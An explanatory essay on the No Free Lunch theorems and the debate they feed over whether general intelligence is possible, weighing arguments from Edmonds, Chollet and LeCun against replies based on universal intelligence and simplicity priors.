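# The No Free Lunch Theorem as an Objection to General Intelligence

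## What the No Free Lunch theorems prove

The No Free Lunch theorems are mathematical results about search and machine learning. They show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given the same weight. David Wolpert published the version for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published the version for search in 1997. The name comes from the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch, because an algorithm that does well on some problems does correspondingly worse on the rest.

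François Chollet, Yann LeCun and other AI researchers have used the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that general intelligence, in the sense of competence across every possible task, is an incoherent idea. Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter, Demis Hassabis and others reply that the real world is not an even mixture of all possible problems. The dispute is about what follows from the proofs, which are short and rest on assumptions that can be stated exactly.

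### Search

Suppose a courier company wants a short delivery route. The candidate solutions are the possible routes, and the *objective function* is the rule that scores each candidate, here by the length of the route. The theorems assume that the searcher does not know this rule and can learn a candidate's score only by trying it. A search algorithm is any procedure that takes the candidates tried so far and their scores, and picks an untried one. Picking at random counts, as do evolutionary algorithms, which produce new candidates by varying and combining earlier ones that scored well.

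Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked how two such algorithms compare over all possible objective functions. Let $X$ be the set of candidates (the inputs) and $Y$ the set of possible scores, both finite. There are then $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible functions, and each of them counts as one problem. Run algorithm $A$ on function $f$ for $m$ evaluations and write down the scores in the order in which they appear; call that list $d$. The theorem is that for any two algorithms $A$ and $B$, any $m$ and any list $d$,

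$$\sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, A) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, B)$$

If we add up the probability that an algorithm produces a given list of scores over all functions, the total is the same for every algorithm. Any performance measure that depends only on the scores, such as the best score found in $m$ evaluations, therefore has the same average over all functions for every algorithm. The result also covers algorithms that make random choices, and Wolpert and Macready prove a similar one for objective functions that change during the search.

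Averaged over all functions, hill climbing, which keeps moving to a better neighbouring candidate, does no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which keeps moving to a worse one, and neither does better than random picks. This is surprising because hill climbing seems an obviously sensible way to look for a maximum.

The proof counts the functions that would give a fixed list of $m$ scores to an algorithm that makes no random choices. The algorithm has to pick its first candidate before it has any data, and whichever candidate it picks, exactly one in every $|Y|$ functions gives it the first score on the list. For those functions, the first score determines the second candidate. Every possible score at that untried candidate is equally common among them, so one in $|Y|$ of them also matches the second score. After $m$ steps, $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions remain, whichever algorithm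 is used. When all functions are weighted equally, the values already seen carry no information about the values not yet seen, so the choice of the next point cannot matter.

### An example with three inputs

The smallest interesting case fits in a table. It has three inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are eight possible functions. The function written 011 has value 0 at input 1 and value 1 at inputs 2 and 3. The aim is to find a 1 within two evaluations. One algorithm checks input 1 and then input 2, and the other checks input 3 and then input 1.

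| Function | Inputs 1, 2 | Inputs 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | miss | miss |
| 001 | miss | found |
| 011 | found | found |
| 111 | found | found |
| 010 | found | miss |
| 100 | found | found |
| 101 | found | found |
| 110 | found | found |
| Total found | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No algorithm can succeed on more than six of the eight functions. An algorithm fails when both of its evaluations return 0, which happens for exactly two of the functions. This is true for any order of checks, even if the second check depends on the result of the first.

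Now suppose that only the top four functions can occur, whose values never decrease from left to right. Checking input 3 first succeeds in three of the four, failing only on 000, which contains no 1. Checking inputs 1 and 2 succeeds in two. The bottom half of the table offsets this advantage, because there the algorithm that starts at input 3 finds a 1 in three cases and the other algorithm finds one in all four.

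The restriction to four functions is an example of a *prior*, an assignment of probabilities to the possible problems before any data come in. It gives 000, 001, 011 and 111 a probability of one quarter each and the others zero. For any prior $P(f)$, Wolpert and Macready write the chance that an algorithm produces a given list of scores as

$$P(d \mid m, A) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, A)\,P(f)$$

In each term of the sum, one factor describes the algorithm and the other, $P(f)$, is the probability that it will meet problem $f$. An algorithm performs well when it gets its good results on the problems that have high probability. If the prior is the *uniform distribution*, every possible problem is equally likely, so $P(f)$ is a constant. Taking it out of the sum leaves the sum in the theorem.

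If all functions are equally likely, no search algorithm does better on average than blind guessing. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of evaluations that any non-repeating algorithm needs to find an optimal candidate, over all functions with $n$ optimal candidates, as $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$, where $|X|$ is the total number of candidates. With a million candidates and a single best one, that is about half a million evaluations.

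Wolpert and Macready write that the problems a practitioner faces will certainly not have a uniform prior, and that they chose one for theoretical reasons. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) calls the uniform prior a tool for comparing algorithms, but he also says that knowing only that the prior is non-uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm.

### Learning

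Supervised learning is the task of predicting labels for unseen inputs from a set of labelled examples, the training set. One example is an email filter that learns from messages marked "spam" or "not spam". A supervised learner receives a fixed set of values and has to guess the rest of the function, whereas search collects new values one at a time to find a good one. *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian's commentary on the 1997 paper, traces both versions of the theorem to the same insight.

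The idea behind the learning theorems is old. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* starts its history with David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that even constant experience of one thing following another gives no reason to infer anything about cases beyond that experience. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, stated mathematically that positive performance in some learning situations comes with an equal amount of negative performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms, there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first makes fewer errors as on which the second does.

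The errors that count are those on inputs outside the training set, since a learner could get the training examples right simply by memorising them. In the simplest setting the labels contain no noise and every mistake costs the same. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, put the result for that setting in one line. Under the uniform distribution, every algorithm has an expected error rate on unseen inputs of

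$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

With two labels, this error rate is one half for any training set, the same as a coin flip's. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the assumption behind this result with the colour of the sky. If every possible sequence of sky colours is equally likely, then after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is exactly as likely as a blue one.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. A function takes inputs from 0 to 18 and returns values from 0 to 18. In the training set, 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) fit these three observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible values. Most people will guess that the function returns its input, and so sends 0 to 0. The cubic $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, with arithmetic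 modulo 19 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19), also matches all three observations, but it sends 0 to 9.

A learner that prefers the straight line to the cubic has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The bias may be an explicit prior, or it may be implicit in the design of the algorithm. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if a learner tries to do without a bias by starting from the uniform distribution, it still assigns a probability of 1/19 to each possible value at 0 after updating correctly on the observations.

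### Cross-validation against its opposite

Wolpert's best-known illustration compares two ways of choosing between learning methods. In cross-validation, researchers hide part of the training data, train each candidate method on the rest, and keep the method that makes the fewest mistakes on the hidden part. In anti-cross-validation, they do the same but keep the method that makes the *most* mistakes.

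Suppose two scientists choose from the same fixed list of methods, one using cross-validation and the other anti-cross-validation. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure is a rule that turns a training set into predictions, so it counts as a learning algorithm under the theorem. Averaged over all target functions, anti-cross-validation therefore performs as well as cross-validation.

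The three-input functions show how this can be true. Let the candidate methods be "always answer 0" and "always answer 1", and let the training set contain inputs 1 and 2, both with label 1. Cross-validation selects "always answer 1" and predicts a 1 at input 3, while anti-cross-validation selects the other method and predicts a 0. Two functions fit the training data, and cross-validation is right on 111 and anti-cross-validation on 110. The same happens when both labels are 0, and when the labels differ, the two candidate methods tie. But if only the four non-decreasing functions can occur, cross-validation does better, because it is right on 000 and 111 and wrong on 001, while anti-cross-validation is right only on 001.

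Wolpert concedes that he finds it difficult to construct realistic functions on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. But he argues that the preference for cross-validation must correspond to some prior over the functions that the world contains. Scientists often debate whether to favour smooth functions or simple ones, but they almost never debate this prior, which Wolpert says is quite difficult to express mathematically.

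### When exactly the equality holds

The 1997 theorem averages over all possible functions, but search algorithms can also perform equally over smaller sets. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if shuffling any member's values among the inputs always gives a function in the set. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all non-repeating search algorithms perform equally over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. The set of non-decreasing functions is not, since it includes the function with values 0, 0, 1 but not those with values 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 0.

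Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted how many sets pass. Shuffling never changes how often each value occurs, so the functions fall into groups with the same number of 0s and 1s, and a closed set has to include either the whole of a group or none of it. Three inputs with two values give four groups:

- 000
- 001, 010 and 100
- 011, 101 and 110
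- 111

A closed set contains either all of a group or none of it, so there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ non-empty closed sets out of $2^8 - 1 = 255$ non-empty sets. With four inputs the count is 31 out of 65,535, and the share keeps falling rapidly as the number of inputs grows.

By that count closed sets are rare, but they might still be the ones that matter in practice, because nobody draws their problems as a random set of functions. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry and answer it with a second argument. In most real problems, some candidates are neighbours of others, and scores do not jump arbitrarily between neighbours. An example is the set of temperature maps on which adjacent towns never differ by more than five degrees, although distant towns may differ by thirty. Shuffling the values of a map with a thirty-degree spread can put the hottest and coldest readings in adjacent towns. The shuffled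 map breaks the five-degree limit, so it is not in the set, and the set is not closed. A cap on the number of local minima also prevents a set from being closed, if the cap is below the highest number that shuffling could produce.

Igel and Toussaint also extended the theorem to functions that are not equally likely. All algorithms then perform equally on average if and only if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. In the three-input case, the function 111 could have a probability of 90 per cent, and no algorithm would have an advantage as long as 001, 010 and 100 had the same probability as each other, and so did 011, 101 and 110. But almost every possible prior violates the condition. The priors that satisfy it have measure zero, just as a line has no area within a plane. A violation guarantees only that some algorithms differ on some measure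 of performance, which Igel and Toussaint call a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. The size of the difference, and which algorithm it favours, depend on the prior.

In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) ran all 24 fixed orders of visiting four inputs on all 16 binary functions. Over the full set, the results agreed with the theorem. On new sets of functions built by adding and subtracting the original ones, some orders consistently did better than others.

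### What the theorems leave out

Both $X$ and $Y$ must be finite. Wolpert and Macready consider this a mild restriction, since a digital computer can represent only finitely many numbers. But the theorem's assumptions cannot hold in continuous optimisation, and *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) points out that some algorithms perform better on average there.

The theorems also compare average performance, and two algorithms with the same average can differ in how often and by how much each beats the other. Wolpert and Macready construct a pair in which one algorithm beats the other by a certain margin on some function but never loses by that margin on any function. The second algorithm's wins are smaller but more numerous, so the averages are equal.

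Wolpert and Macready count only evaluations of distinct candidates, although many practical algorithms keep no record of the candidates they have tried and return to the same ones. If repeats count too, the equality between algorithms can fail. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting candidates breaks the closure condition on which the theorem depends. The resulting advantage is modest, because any algorithm can avoid repeats by keeping a list of the candidates it has tried.

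A larger omission is computing time, which Wolpert and Macready exclude from their results along with any other measure that depends on more than the scores. Two algorithms that find the same scores in the same number of evaluations rank as equals, even if one needs a second to choose its next candidate and the other needs a century.

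## The case against general intelligence

The No Free Lunch theorems are about algorithms and functions, so drawing a conclusion about intelligence from them requires further premises. Critics of general intelligence have added different premises and reached different conclusions. Some hold that no intelligence can be effective on every possible problem, and others that intelligence only makes sense relative to a particular problem. A more recent argument is that specialised systems will outperform broad ones because resources are finite.

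### Impossibility

Bruce Edmonds, a researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, argued for impossibility in a chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009). He starts from the role of learning. A program that only reasons needs consistent information, and enough of it to settle the question. A learner can also cope when the information falls short, for example by running an experiment, or by deciding which of two contradictory beliefs to drop. Edmonds concludes that any intelligence able to work without outside help has to learn, and he then applies the theorem to learning:

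1. Any intelligence that works on its own has to learn. (Added)
2. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm does better than any other. (Theorem)
3. A universal intelligence would have to learn effectively whatever the problem. (Added, as a definition)
4. Therefore a universal intelligence is impossible.

The argument is valid if "whatever the problem" covers every possible problem, since no algorithm can beat blind guessing on all of them.

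Edmonds also considers an obvious fix, giving a system many algorithms and a controller that picks the right one for each problem. He replies that this replaces the search for a solution with a search for the right algorithm, which is usually no easier.

Edmonds concedes that the theorem is "highly abstract", since people rarely face problems dominated by strange functions, such as those that are discontinuous everywhere. He thinks it still shows that a learner must exploit some knowledge of its domain, even if only that the functions are continuous, and that the learner will be efficient only where that knowledge holds. But the theorem does not limit how wide such a domain can be. Edmonds adds that a wider domain may mean lower efficiency, which is plausible but not part of the theorem.

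Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, went further and concluded that intelligence cannot be general. They argue that any algorithm, however clever, will have "blind spots" where another algorithm, possibly a simpler one, would serve its goals better. They point out that rats can be better than humans at navigating mazes, and they reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence with humans at the top. The theorem supports the existence of blind spots, but it gives no reason to expect them on problems that anyone will actually face.

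Blake Richards, who works on AI and neuroscience at McGill University, said in a 2022 podcast interview that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) means being "literally good at anything", mathematicians have proved it impossible. He added that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI for, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people care about.

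Richards relies on intuition for those tasks. He accepts that a machine could be as general as a human, perhaps more so, but he doubts that any single system will predict protein structures, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a family visit. Large language models of the time transferred well to related language tasks, but he had seen no convincing demonstration of transfer to arbitrary ones. He also read the results for Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many kinds of task, as showing that training within a domain still worked better than training across all domains. Because this evidence comes from particular networks, better ones could overturn it.

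### Relativity

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues against the hypothesis that a "seed AI" slightly better than humans at solving problems in general could design a better AI, which would design a better one again, with capability growing rapidly until humans are far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who coined the term "seed AI", quotes the essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

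Chollet writes that there is no general intelligence, and that we know this "for a fact" from the theorem. He argues that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it can be understood only "with respect to a specific problem". He adds that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised. The AI systems of 2017 played Go or sorted images into 10,000 categories, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human.

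Chollet uses two cases to argue that human intelligence is deeply specialised. He first imagines a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that it would learn to use eight limbs, or survive for more than a few days, because a human brain comes with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes set in a moving head. His second case is feral children, who grow up without human culture. He says they become "effectively animals" and can no longer acquire language when they return to society, although he admits that the evidence is scarce.

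From this he moves to the intelligence explosion. If intelligence depends on a body, an environment and an upbringing, he argues, nobody can increase it arbitrarily "merely by tuning its brain", just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not increase the output of a whole factory line. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. No problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. (Theorem)
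2. Therefore intelligence exists only relative to a specific problem. (Added, though Chollet presents it as a consequence of the theorem)
3. Human intelligence depends on a human body, environment and culture, and any other intelligence depends on its own equivalents. (Added)
4. Improving one part of such a system achieves little while the other parts stay the same. (Added)
5. Therefore an AI cannot start an intelligence explosion by improving its own "brain".

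The weakest step in the argument is from "all possible problems" to "a specific problem". An algorithm that does no better than chance across all possible problems may do well on one problem, on ten thousand, or on every problem that has ever come up on Earth. The theorem gives no reason to expect any one of these over the others. The later claims about bodies, culture and bottlenecks would be just as strong or weak without the theorem.

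Those claims have to rest on Chollet's examples. Nobody has put a human brain into an octopus. Yudkowsky replies that even if the brain's motor areas could not adapt, people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He answers the example of feral children by pointing out that human vision also fails to develop properly without visual input. Evolution can rely on anything that is always present in a child's surroundings, so humans' need for culture to develop does not rule out a designer building the same information into a machine. Both replies are partly speculative, but they show that the examples are compatible with an intelligence much more adaptable than ours.

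Chollet gives another argument that brains are not the bottleneck. If they were, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words, and could have done little with the gift. Yudkowsky answers that human brains differ very little from one another. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his career is little evidence of what a machine with such a brain could do.

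Chollet's argument also does not rule out an intelligence explosion. He denies that intelligence can increase *arbitrarily* through changes to the brain alone, but an explosion could stop at some limit and still leave humans far behind. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI reply that even if a system needs some experience of its environment, it does not follow that it needs a lot, or that getting it takes decades rather than days.

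Richards has a related doubt about intelligence explosions that does not depend on bodies or culture. He suspects that an AI that is very good at writing AI code would not be good at much else. It might produce a successor that is even better at writing code but just as narrow. Whether he is right depends on how far skills transfer, which the theorem does not settle either.

### Chollet's later definition

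In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet allowed for a limited kind of generality. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (what is built in before it starts to learn), its experience (the practice or data it then receives) and the difficulty of generalisation.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first learned more efficiently. If its programmers had written the winning strategy into it beforehand, its faster progress would be weak evidence of its intelligence. Repeating the comparison over many different games, or a wider set of tasks, measures how efficiently a system learns across that set.

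Chollet's definition of intelligence keeps what is right in the appeal to No Free Lunch, because it lets a learner have prior assumptions but requires that they be counted. It also requires a stated range of tasks, and he describes human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense". That is a much weaker claim than the 2017 statement that general intelligence does not exist, and it allows one system to be more general than another.

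### Specialisation

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects even this use of the word. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave the example of chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

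LeCun also co-wrote the fullest statement of the case. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not actually good at chess. They point out that computers play far better than he does and that a program that can beat him is no longer especially hard to write, so he seems good only because other humans are worse. They conclude that humans seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots, and that human abilities are adaptations to the tasks that mattered for survival.

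The chess example shows that humans can fall far short of the best possible performance, but it is less convincing as evidence about the range of things they can learn. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, yet Carlsen learned to play it well enough to beat every other human. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that adapting to a task must mean reaching a high level at it, and that humans should not set the standard. By that standard humans are not general, but a system that could learn almost anything moderately well would also fail.

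Their argument against building general systems starts with No Free Lunch and then puts it "differently", in terms of energy. A system with a finite amount of energy will do better if it concentrates on a finite set of tasks than if it spreads the energy over infinitely many. If it divides a budget $E$ equally among $n$ tasks, each task gets

$$\frac{E}{n}$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

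1. Every real system has finite energy, memory and time. (Added)
2. Resources spent on one task are not available for others, so broader systems do worse at each task. (Added)
3. An algorithm does better than others only on problems that suit its assumptions. (Theorem)
4. Human abilities suit the tasks that evolution made important. (Added)
5. Therefore specialists will outperform generalists, and human generality is an illusion.

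The energy argument is separate from No Free Lunch. The theorem leaves out energy, memory and computing time, so it would hold even for a searcher with unlimited resources. The energy argument does not require all problems to be equally likely, so showing that the real world has structure would answer the No Free Lunch objection but not the energy argument.

The argument's weak point is the claim that broader systems do worse at each task. Dividing $E$ by $n$ assumes that work on one task doesn't help with any other. But someone who learns to read makes the effort once and then uses the skill to study law, follow recipes and repair engines. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can also do harm when tasks compete for the same capacity in a network, an effect called negative transfer. Which effect is larger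 is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the tasks and the size of the system.

They expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at folding proteins unless it has specialised parts. Some large models already work this way, sending each input to a subset of their parameters. If a single system can contain many specialists, the argument is more about how to build a broad system than about whether one can exist.

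Goldfeder and colleagues then judge existing definitions of AGI by whether the goal is feasible, whether the definition is consistent and whether anyone could measure progress towards it. None of the seven entries in their list passes. They reject Chollet's 2019 definition as inconsistent because they regard "general in a limited sense" as a contradiction. Universal intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of an agent's performance across all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones, fails because it is not feasible with finite resources. The definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" appears twice. They reject it once as inconsistent, because economically valuable work is only a subset of tasks, and once because the list of tests would never end.

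In place of AGI, they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They consider the goal feasible because the system does not need every skill at once, but they leave open what counts as useful.

This is a very broad target. They reject Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can do, as not truly general. Their own definition also includes physical tasks and tasks beyond human reach, and it requires better than human performance. They acknowledge that a critic might call the disagreement semantic, and reply that semantics matter when a word names the goal of a whole field. That may justify dropping the word "general", but it doesn't give us reason to expect less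 capable machines.

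## The reply that the world has structure

In the No Free Lunch objection, "general" means better than other algorithms on a uniform average over all possible problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a strict version, arguing that anyone who says a system learns generally is assuming some distribution of tasks, and that once they fix one, they lose "any claim to universality".

Defenders of general intelligence agree that a learner needs a distribution over problems. But a distribution can favour some problems and still give some chance to every problem that a computer could describe. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used a distribution of this kind to define intelligence.

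### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment might be a game of chess, a maze or a coin-guessing game. The *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ is

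$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over $E$, the set of all computable environments, including those that involve chance. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so this value stays finite however long the interaction lasts.

$K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 20 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a complexity of 30 bits. A prior like this, which favors environments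 with shorter programs, is called a *simplicity prior*.

Legg and Hutter could not have used a uniform distribution, because there are infinitely many computable environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Some environments have to count more than others, but mathematically these need not be the simple ones. Legg and Hutter favored simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

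Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure by ranking several agents. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does extremely well in the chess environment. But chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its universal intelligence is very low. A program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations ranks higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. A version with a longer memory ranks higher still, since it can also win a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down".

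AIXI gets the top score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score. They suggest that humans might not score that high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. This suggestion is consistent with LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised.

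"Universal Intelligence" attributes the No Free Lunch objection to Edmonds, among others, and replies that the theorem does not apply "for the simple reason that we have not taken a uniform distribution". This is right, but a non-uniform distribution is not enough by itself. Igel and Toussaint showed that all algorithms still perform equally well on average if every function is as likely as its shuffled versions. The simplicity prior breaks this symmetry. A long string of labels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a much shorter program than an irregular shuffle of the same labels, so it is more probable under the prior.

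### Learning under a simplicity prior

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, uses a simplicity prior for prediction. It starts with every computable process $\mu$ that could generate a sequence, gives each a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and updates the weights as data arrive. It predicts the next symbol by taking the weighted average of all the processes' predictions. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) states the classical guarantee that if process $\mu$ generates the data, the expected total squared error over an unlimited number of predictions is at most a constant times $K(\mu)$. If a short program generates the data, this bound is low, even though the method has no advance information about which program it is.

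Lattimore and Hutter asked whether a simplicity prior also helps in supervised learning, where feedback stops after the training set. They first proved that it offers a "(possibly small)" free lunch. When there are two labels and the training set contains all but a fixed number of the inputs, some algorithm has an expected error rate below one half, provided the total number of inputs is large enough.

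The algorithm in the proof predicts 1 if every training label is 1, and otherwise does no worse than chance. The function that always returns 1 keeps at least a fixed amount of prior probability however many inputs there are, while the functions that return 1 throughout the training set and then deviate become less and less probable. In Lattimore and Hutter's sky example, a long enough run of blue skies makes a blue sky tomorrow more likely than a green one. They call the result "extremely weak" because it shows only that the error rate is below one half, not by how much.

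Their main theorem is about an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. If the training set is a small random sample from a large and easily described set of inputs, the algorithm's error rate is at most roughly

$$\frac{2K(f)}{m}$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the true function given the inputs, and $m$ is the number of training examples. For a function with a complexity of 10,000 bits and a million examples, that is about 2 per cent. The bound holds for each function separately, so it does not require functions to turn up with the probabilities that the prior gives them. For a function without structure, $K(f)$ is about as large as the number of inputs, and the bound is useless.

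The training data must also vary. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen four-digit binary strings and label each with its first digit. If the training set contains only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest consistent function is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random sample would probably avoid this. The algorithm is also uncomputable, although ordinary compression programs can approximate Kolmogorov complexity.

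A system that approximates Solomonoff induction very closely on average can still do very badly in some complex environments. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens, exceeds that of Solomonoff induction by at most $\eta$ bits. Averaged over environments according to the simplicity prior, the extra prediction error is only proportional to $\eta$. In a single environment $\mu$ with complexity $K(\mu)$, it can reach the order of $\eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$, which is about a million when $\eta$ is one thousandth of a bit and $K(\mu)$ is 30 bits.

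### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. To define $K$, we have to choose a universal computer, the *reference machine*, and measure the length of all programs on it. A task that takes thousands of lines on one machine could be a single built-in command on another.

The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing the machine changes the complexity of any object by at most the length of a translator. The number of errors that Solomonoff induction makes on a computable sequence therefore changes by at most a constant. However, the constant may be large, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it matters in comparisons with specialised methods that use background information.

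Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be and described their results as "entirely negative".

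"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The prior assigns a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. If the policy is to do nothing, AIXI with this prior will do nothing as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so. It cannot learn from experience that the punishment isn't real, because it would have to deviate to find out.

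AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a reference machine that makes its score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Another of their constructions reproduces the No Free Lunch result. They design a reference machine for an agent with a finite lifetime, with programs that scramble the agent's actions in every possible way, all weighted equally. The agent's observations then do not depend on its actions, so every policy has the same expected reward. This prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so including them all does not guarantee that any agent will outperform another.

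These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that they should count as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal requires short translators to and from some standard machine, but somebody then has to choose the standard. The requirement might not exclude much either. If the dogmatic prior keeps the agent obedient until its expected reward falls below one thousandth, a ten-bit translator is enough to run the standard machine's programs on the bad one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that no class of machines with good properties for induction can allow arbitrary weights.

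Prediction is safer than action because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. More exploration can help an agent overcome a bad prior, but the exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The reply to No Free Lunch still holds, because the theorem does not apply to a simplicity prior. But Wolpert's demand that somebody defend the choice of prior now applies to the choice of reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, point out that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. They favour programs that are short for someone who already has all the information available to us, and no longer look for an absolute notion of simplicity.

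### What generality costs in coin flips

Yudkowsky's argument in the MIRI reply to Chollet does not need an exact measure of intelligence. He puts four predictors of coin flips in order of how many kinds of pattern they can learn:

- A fixed rule gives heads a probability of 73 per cent on every flip. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias.
- Laplace's rule of succession estimates the bias from the data. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$, so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6.
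- A human can also notice a repeating pattern such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the flips are heads.
- Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a program much shorter than the data can generate.

Yudkowsky says that the more general predictors need not do much worse than guessing even when the flips are random. We can check this for Laplace's rule by charging a predictor $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for each flip, where $p$ is the probability that it gave to the actual outcome. Always guessing 50 per cent costs one bit per flip. Over $n$ flips with $h$ heads, in any order, Laplace's rule costs

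$$\log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{h}$$

For 1,000 flips, the totals to the nearest bit are:

| Number of heads | Guessing 50% | Fixed 73% rule | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |
| 730 | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |

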